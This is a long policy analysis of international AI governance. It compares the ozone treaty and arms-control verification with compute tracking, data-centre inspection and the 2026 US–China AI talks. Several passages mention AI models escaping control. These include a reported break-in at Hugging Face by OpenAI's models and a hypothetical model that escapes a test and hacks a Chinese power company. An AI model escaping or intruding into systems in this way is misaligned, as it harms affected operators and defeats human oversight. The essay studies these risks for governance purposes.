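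No country imposed trade sanctions on China. Emissions fell within about a year of the first study, so public exposure probably mattered, although outsiders can't tell how much Beijing wanted to protect its reputation and how much it wanted to enforce its own ban. Beijing also gave up very little, because the offenders were small factories breaking Chinese law and cheaper foam gave China no strategic advantage. The case is weaker evidence about what would happen if a government itself decided to cheat on something it considered vital.

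The illegal production also went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. It left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foam and other products, which will leak it for decades. There is a similar problem today with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose measured emissions are higher than governments report. In November 2026 members agreed only to encourage countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, and WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

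### How AI compares with CFCs

A country can gain by acting alone on some AI risks, such as faulty medical software. When the United States cut its CFCs, other countries' emissions did no more damage than before, and no rival became more powerful, but if it slowed frontier AI development, it could lose its lead. No government has estimates of AI's dangers as solid as the link the EPA drew between ultraviolet light and skin cancer, which came from decades of medical data.

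Many uses of AI have harmless substitutes, but not all do. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, and a chatbot that refuses to help build a weapon can still write a business letter. But a model that finds flaws in software is useful to defenders for the same reason it is useful to attackers, so no harmless substitute can do the same job.

A few American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, just as a handful of companies made most CFCs. A treaty could constrain the developers of new models much as the Montreal Protocol constrained DuPont. It would have far less effect on open-weight models already in circulation, because anyone can copy them for almost nothing, whereas somebody has to manufacture every tonne of CFC-11.

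Scientists agree much less about AI. Researchers broadly accept that criminals use models in cyberattacks, but they disagree about whether AI systems are likely to escape human control.

The largest difference is that violations of AI rules are harder to detect. A scientist on Jeju could discover illegal production in Shandong without China's permission, because the gas crossed the sea. Training a model releases nothing comparable. Outsiders can look for large data centres or track chip sales, but neither shows what a developer is training or which safety tests it has skipped.

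Trade limits would also be harder to apply to AI. The Montreal Protocol required members to consider banning imports of goods that non-members had made with CFCs but that contained none, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the members decided this was not feasible. The proposed import bans for uncertified AI would have to cover this kind of product.

Optimists have a good reply to part of this comparison, which is that several of the conditions that helped Montreal did not exist when governments signed it. Commercial substitutes for many uses arrived only afterwards because, as Inside Climate News notes, the treaty assured chemical companies of a growing market. Negotiators agreed on a 50% cut in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. India and China had little to gain from joining until members created the fund. An AI agreement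 could likewise begin with modest requirements, such as incident reports and shared tests, and include a procedure for tightening them as the evidence improves. Requiring safety tests could also give companies a reason to invent better and cheaper ones.

But the American gain from acting alone, over a trillion dollars by the EPA's figures, did not depend on the treaty. Neither did outside detection, because scientists had been measuring CFCs in the air since the early 1970s, more than a decade before the treaty. For AI, much of the necessary evidence is inside data centres, where inspectors can see it only if a government lets them in.

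## Arms control between rivals and the problem of verification

Scientists detected China's illegal CFC-11 emissions using measurements taken in Japan and South Korea, and China gave up nothing of strategic value by stopping them. Governments in an arms race, however, hide their work from enemies, and one that cheats successfully might win a war. If a lead in AI can bring decisive power, an agreement to limit AI would resemble arms control more than the ozone treaty.

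### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that arm against each other often end up with the same balance of power they started with and much less money, so both would gain by agreeing to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments could prove they are complying by letting in enough inspectors, but refuse because inspectors also learn other things. Someone who searches a base for banned missiles also sees its defences, which helps in planning an attack. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating but too little to make an attack tempting.

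A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much inspection is enough. Suppose that a state can arm in secret at a cost of k. It succeeds with probability λ and then gains G. If it hasn't yet succeeded, monitors catch it with probability τ. Either way the deal ends, and the state loses the deal's benefits, S. It will keep the deal when

[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k

Let λ be 0.1, k be 1 and S be 10. Monitors must then catch at least a third of attempts if success is worth 50, and almost nine in ten if it is worth 100. If inspections thorough enough to catch more than 60% would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, the rivals can make a deal when success is worth 50 but not when it is worth 100. In the full model, they could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing but violations, because the inspections could be as thorough as necessary.

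Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, which contributed to the invasion in 2003.

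### Weapons that look like civilian products

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an observer can tell the military version of each from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

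| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: the "dead zone" |

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become harder or easier to tell apart over time. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit and relied on their own intelligence to check, because they could tell a bomb in orbit from a scientific satellite. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also disable one, and armed forces and companies used satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union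 used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, but long-range missiles became easy to recognize once both superpowers put them in underground silos.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems can run on the same code, and many weapons and commercial products will use AI, so a government that let inspectors examine one system might expose many others. Only five of the technologies they study are in this category, and they don't claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate. They also treat AI as a single technology in their forecast. A data centre that trains frontier models is far larger and rarer than a drone with AI software, so inspectors may be able to monitor the data centre but not the drone.

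### Four arms control records

| Agreement | Terms | Checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Limits on five countries' battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and newspapers | Largely held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Complete ban | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Complete ban and destruction of stocks | Inspections of stores and private factories | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
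| US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties, from 1972 | Limits on long-range missiles and a ban on medium-range ones | Satellites, later also inspections | Large cuts, but the last treaty expired in February 2026 |

The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. According to Coe and Vaynman, the British Admiralty thought it could count them without inspections. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Britain also opposed inspections of its forces because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

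Spies could miss small violations of the naval limits, but these did not end the agreement. Japan wanted a larger fleet than the treaty allowed, so in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. Good monitoring had shown each navy that the others were mostly complying, but it could not change Japan's wish for a larger fleet.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not set up a system to monitor compliance. Members could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an agency that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries could not prove otherwise. Much of the truth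 came out only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe this problem, which arises because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon.

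Chemistry is also widespread in industry, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into private factories. Few armed forces relied on chemical weapons for many tasks, so inspections threatened companies' secrets more than military ones. The chemical industry helped design the procedures, and companies can cover equipment inspectors don't need to see. Members destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under international supervision.

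Inspectors did less well with undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks in 2017 and 2018. Russia vetoed an extension of one of the investigations, and the convention's members did little beyond suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021. The treaty lets any member request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

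The missile treaties show that enemies will accept inspectors if the inspections are narrow. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles instead let each side continuously monitor one of the other's factories. At the Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but thought they would detect enough of them.

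The inspections lasted only while both governments wanted them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the checks under New START, the last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

AI chips are the closest equivalent to the battleships that naval treaties once limited. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) identify three tasks for inspectors: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that a government has hidden, and checking that known chips are used within the rules.

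New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. But China is building its own chip industry, so it would have to let inspectors into its factories too.

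The locations of many existing chips are not publicly known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers had traced 15.7 million to their owners but had located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre depends mostly on its size. The table gives size as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

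| Size in H100s | Power use | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water-cooled equipment | Good, if nobody has disguised it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Everything fits in a 12-metre container | Very poor |

A program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and none of the smaller ones. Small facilities are also hard to pick out from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip facility. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a government trying to hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might succeed. They stress that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies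 may be able to find smaller sites.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A company can use the same data centre to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can't count algorithms, because a better training method may fit in a few files or in a researcher's memory. A model's weights are also easy to copy and hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, says that regulators would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but that people don't understand the dangers well enough to check compliance with such a ban. The paper proposes looking for large training runs instead.

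The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months, such as a requirement to test a frontier model before releasing it widely. Inspectors would check that the operator's declarations were true and that it had not left anything out. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this:

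- Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do.
- Devices on the network cables could compare the data passing between chips with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use or other physical signs of activity.
- Whistleblowers could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could spy on the project.

Inspectors could compare the sensor readings with the operator's records. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 H100s, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days they can perform about 10²⁵ operations. If the records account for only 6 × 10²⁴ and the sensors show that the chips were busy all month, the operator must explain the other 4 × 10²⁴. Inspectors could also check that the operator had not invented the declared work by repeating random parts of it on a computer that both sides trusted, without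 taking the model away.

Baker and colleagues think that staff-based methods could start soonest, although whistleblowing works only if someone who knows about the cheating is willing to report it. Many of the technical methods did not yet exist in 2025 or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Researchers have since worked on some of these gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips when the two sides have no processor they both trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check an operator's declarations against the electric current its chips draw. Both are research projects, and a treaty organization could not yet rely on them against a state determined to cheat.

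Company records might be an easier place to start. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies log all their computing work and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown would cut that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version would be too easy to cheat but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a large company, 6% is still a lot of computing. If the company had a million H100s, it would be 60,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

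### Frontier models that need less computing power

All these methods work better when dangerous models need huge computing power to train. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). California's SB 53 and China's draft export controls both use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold.

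In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Kaplan had said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Even so, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, enough to train a model like many of Anthropic's. Such a data centre is near the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

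Training methods are also improving. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many H100s would be enough to train an equally capable model in the same 290 days.

| | Needs fall threefold a year | Needs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After one year | 3,300 | 1,000 |
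| After two years | 1,100 | 100 |

At either rate, a facility that satellites can find today would be hard to find within two years. A developer can also save computing power by fine-tuning someone else's model, or training it further, which usually takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari adds that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it used more computing power for each answer.

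These figures make a hidden project look easier than it is. A developer also needs computing power to run experiments and generate training data, and Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A government that stole or copied a method could skip many of the experiments, but a rival with far more chips could use the same method to build a better model. Limits on large data centres could therefore slow frontier AI development for some time after they no longer prevent others from building models with today's abilities.

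Regulators could measure something other than computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code. Pretraining loss would also be hard for a rival government to check, because its inspectors would need access to the unreleased model or a trustworthy way to test it.

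### Can rivals trust the checks?

The main argument for feasibility is that inspectors can combine several imperfect methods. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and they want several largely independent checks so that one can catch what another misses. If each of their six methods missed half of all large violations and the failures were unrelated, only one large violation in 64 would escape all six. In practice the failures might be related, because a government that controls the building, the staff and the power supply could interfere with several methods at once.

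Optimists also hope to avoid Coe and Vaynman's dilemma by designing tools that check only one narrow fact, as the missile sensor did. A device might confirm that a model had passed an agreed test without showing anyone its weights. Politics could also change. Baker and colleagues think a near-disaster with AI could lead enemies to cooperate, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Chinese and Western researchers are already studying verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could let the United States and China cooperate on more cross-border risks.

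In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors visiting a power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but AI inspectors might have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using a model, which could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets. The inspectors might also learn which data centre to attack, a serious worry if governments adopt the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues favour.

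Companies are cautious even with inspectors they have invited. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let the American research organization METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. International inspections could work the same way, but only if the Chinese and US governments both trusted the inspectors enough to accept their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

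Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize. Members might run military AI on separate hardware or isolated networks, or give it a technical marker that civilian systems lack. Missile silos also made missiles recognizable, but governments wanted to keep the silos because they protected the missiles. A government that wanted to hide a military AI project could leave out the marker, so the cartel would need a way to detect the omission.

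Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating what states do with AI, since other states may be able to see the effects. But other states would learn of a violation only after the damage was done, and some conduct is hard to observe even then. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that the two leaders agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, but neither side explained how this would work.

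The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different agreements in mind. Vaynman and Volpe have the better case on military software, which a government can hide on ordinary computers. But Baker and colleagues are more convincing about training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months, because these are large, slow and few, as battleships were. The verification methods they propose still need years of development, and improvements in training are making these runs smaller in the meantime.

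Governments could start registering new chips before they agree on any limits. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once inspectors track every new chip, they need to search only for those already in use. Each year without a register adds to the number of chips they would have to find.

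## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

A chip register and data-centre inspections would each need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, which had agreed on very little about AI before 2026. In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley declaration, acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but setting no limits on it. In May 2024 their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva for a day but did not issue a joint statement or schedule a second round. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not legally binding and did not cover how companies develop AI.

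### The September summit in Washington

Officials took up AI again in September 2026, during trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Xi then flew to Washington for a three-day summit. On 24 September Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same way (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In China's account of the talks, however, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

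The summit produced two agreements on AI. The White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for communicating about incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and a further dialogue in November. It added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The two governments' published accounts match, so there is little doubt about what they agreed.

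The United States and China disagree about what their talks are for. On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two governments also use different terms. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Guo continued to call it AI.

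### Which incidents would count

The two governments have not said publicly what would count as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

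Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted more detail. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the talks for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the November dialogue would cover. It listed three subjects:

- a shared way to classify AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
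- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens if a government fails to report one
- a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows why the definition matters. It seems similar to the escapes that Yuyuan Tantian describes, but Washington could have decided that it didn't threaten national security and sent no alert, because the victim was an AI platform rather than a power grid or an army.

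Even with a clear definition, a government might prefer to keep quiet. Suppose an American model escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. If Washington says nothing, there is a 20% chance that Beijing will mistake the break-in for an attack and retaliate, doing 100 units of harm to the United States. A warning lowers the chance to 5% but does 10 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets. Washington sends the warning because it reduces the expected harm from retaliation by 15 units, more than the 10 it causes. Now suppose Beijing would probably never trace the break-in, so the chance of retaliation without a warning is only 5%. A warning could then prevent at most 5 units of expected harm, less than the 10 it causes, so Washington stays silent.

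Based on these illustrative numbers, the channel will probably work best for incidents the other country would discover anyway. It would still be useful, because those incidents are the most likely to start a conflict by mistake. Each government would be less likely to learn through the channel about a near miss inside a laboratory in the other country.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, according to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He called this one of the trip's main achievements.

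Bessent described the pledge in three ways. He first spoke of any military decisions, then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. A drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the others. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that a general approves a plan and software carries it out.

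China's official account does not include the pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it also covers civilian systems, but it is reported as Xi's recommendation, not as an agreement between the leaders. The longer Chinese text, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. It also records an agreement to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but does not mention military AI.

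Official summaries of such meetings are short, so the omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. Xi had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons two years earlier. But other governments have no Chinese wording to hold Beijing to.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" has even less substance. It comes from an interview Trump gave NBC, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi both thought there should be at least minimal safeguards, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The phrase does not appear in either Chinese text. Trump's remarks committed neither country to anything, though they were a change of tone from September, when he wanted to leave things as they were.

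The table applies three tests to each item since 2023.

| Item | Does it bind? | Can the other side check it? | Does it limit what firms may build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | It has no specific limits to check | No |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | No | They produced no commitments | No |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | No | Hardly, because command systems are secret | No |
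| Incident channel, September 2026 | Only as a political promise | Only if it learns of an incident in another way | No |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Only as a political promise to meet | Yes, since a missed meeting is obvious | No |
| Military crisis communications, September 2026 | The two sides promised to sign a memorandum | Yes, when it calls and nobody answers | No |
| Pledge on military AI, November 2026 | No, and the two sides have published no common text | Hardly, because a strike looks much the same whoever chose the target | No, it concerns how armed forces use AI |
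| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | No | Not until someone defines them | Not so far |

### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

The White House had said that the next AI dialogue would take place by November. When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date and whether senior officials would attend, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the announcement for a discussion on 23 November, described the dialogue and the channel as still moving forward. A day later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next round. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had taken place. It may have been delayed, or officials may have met without announcing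 it, as they did in September, when the commerce ministry disclosed the meeting afterwards.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Trump told Fox News he expects Xi to come, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). The main unresolved issue is trade. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of their tariff truce.

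A wider agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Miami is unlikely, because the United States is the host and has asked the G20 not to govern AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said as early as July that Washington had cut back the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. The two leaders could still use it to define an incident or publish a common text on military AI, neither of which would require the other members.

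### Rivalry in the same months

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in foreign data centres. China had proposed its own export controls on AI a month earlier. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi were friendly in Shenzhen but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

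By 16 November, the United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, according to a reporter's question in 曾 (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Asked whether the agreement would affect the Shenzhen meeting, Mao replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles. Supply-chain partnerships could support a future agreement on limits, because a group that controls chips and chipmaking machines can decide who gets them. But a group without China looks to Beijing like an attempt to contain it.

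On the day he met Xi, Trump also told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Bessent took a similar position, saying that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His position is consistent if the shared rules cover only how armed forces use AI, but it would be much harder to maintain if they slowed the laboratories down.

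### Trading chips for a shared pace

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes a bargain that would go much further than anything the two governments have agreed to. The United States would give China access to chips, and in return the two countries would develop AI at a shared pace.

The two-state game shows why access to chips might help. Racing alone is worth 4 to each state and joint restraint is worth 3, so each breaks its promise. If access to chips is worth another 2 to China as long as it keeps the deal, restraint is worth 5 and China prefers it. The United States would still be tempted to race, so China would need something to withhold in return. One candidate is rare earths, the metals manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two countries are still in dispute over their supply.

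The order of delivery also matters. Suppose the chips are worth 10 a year to China for five years, and China could gain 30 once by secretly breaking the deal. If the United States delivers all the chips at once, China has nothing left to lose by cheating. If it delivers them in yearly instalments and stops as soon as it catches a violation, China risks losing up to 50 to gain 30. Renting out the chips would work even better, because the owner can switch off access within minutes, but the United States has just restricted such rentals.

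China might not want American chips enough for the offer to prevent cheating, and the offer is likely to lose value as China's own chip industry improves. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they are already allowed to buy because China is trying to build its own supply, although he thought it was probably many years behind. If domestic chips reduced the value of American ones from 10 a year to 4, five years of deliveries would be worth only 20, and China would again gain more by cheating.

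The chips could also strengthen China's armed forces, which is one reason Washington restricts them. Each side would also have to check that the other's data centres were keeping to the pace, which is harder than counting the chips in them.

A deal that collapsed might leave the world worse off than no deal. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader is less cautious when its lead is smaller. With enmity at 0.5, if chip sales had halved a lead of 0.2 by the time the deal broke down, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. This is a reason to begin with small deliveries and modest limits. The risk is a weaker argument against the deal if China would have caught up anyway.

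### Two readings of the record

Optimists can point to how quickly the talks have progressed. The Geneva talks of 2024 led to no second round, but in 2026 the leaders met three times in seven months and set up a standing dialogue between officials and an emergency channel. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted in September that the talks continued even while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized".

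Rival states have previously agreed on a modest crisis measure and real limits within weeks of each other. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than seven weeks later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline did not cause the treaty, which diplomats had been discussing for years. The two governments left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

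Sceptics reply that the two governments have agreed only on things that required almost no sacrifice. Neither has given up a model, a chip or a month of development. Crisis channels have also failed when needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Distrust remains deep. The full title of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem.

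The sceptics are right that nothing so far shows that either government would accept a limit on its own developers. But there is also no sign that the two have seriously negotiated over one, so it isn't known whether they would refuse. The optimists have the better case on warnings and military use, where a misunderstanding could hurt both countries and neither would fall behind in AI by making a promise.

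A more demanding test would be an agreement on what developers must do before they release a system. In the Caixin article, Abiri proposes this as the next subject for the dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian's list for November did not include it, but did include a shared definition of serious risk, which would be a necessary first step. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might be slow to cooperate with China and that California could start building trust and rules first.
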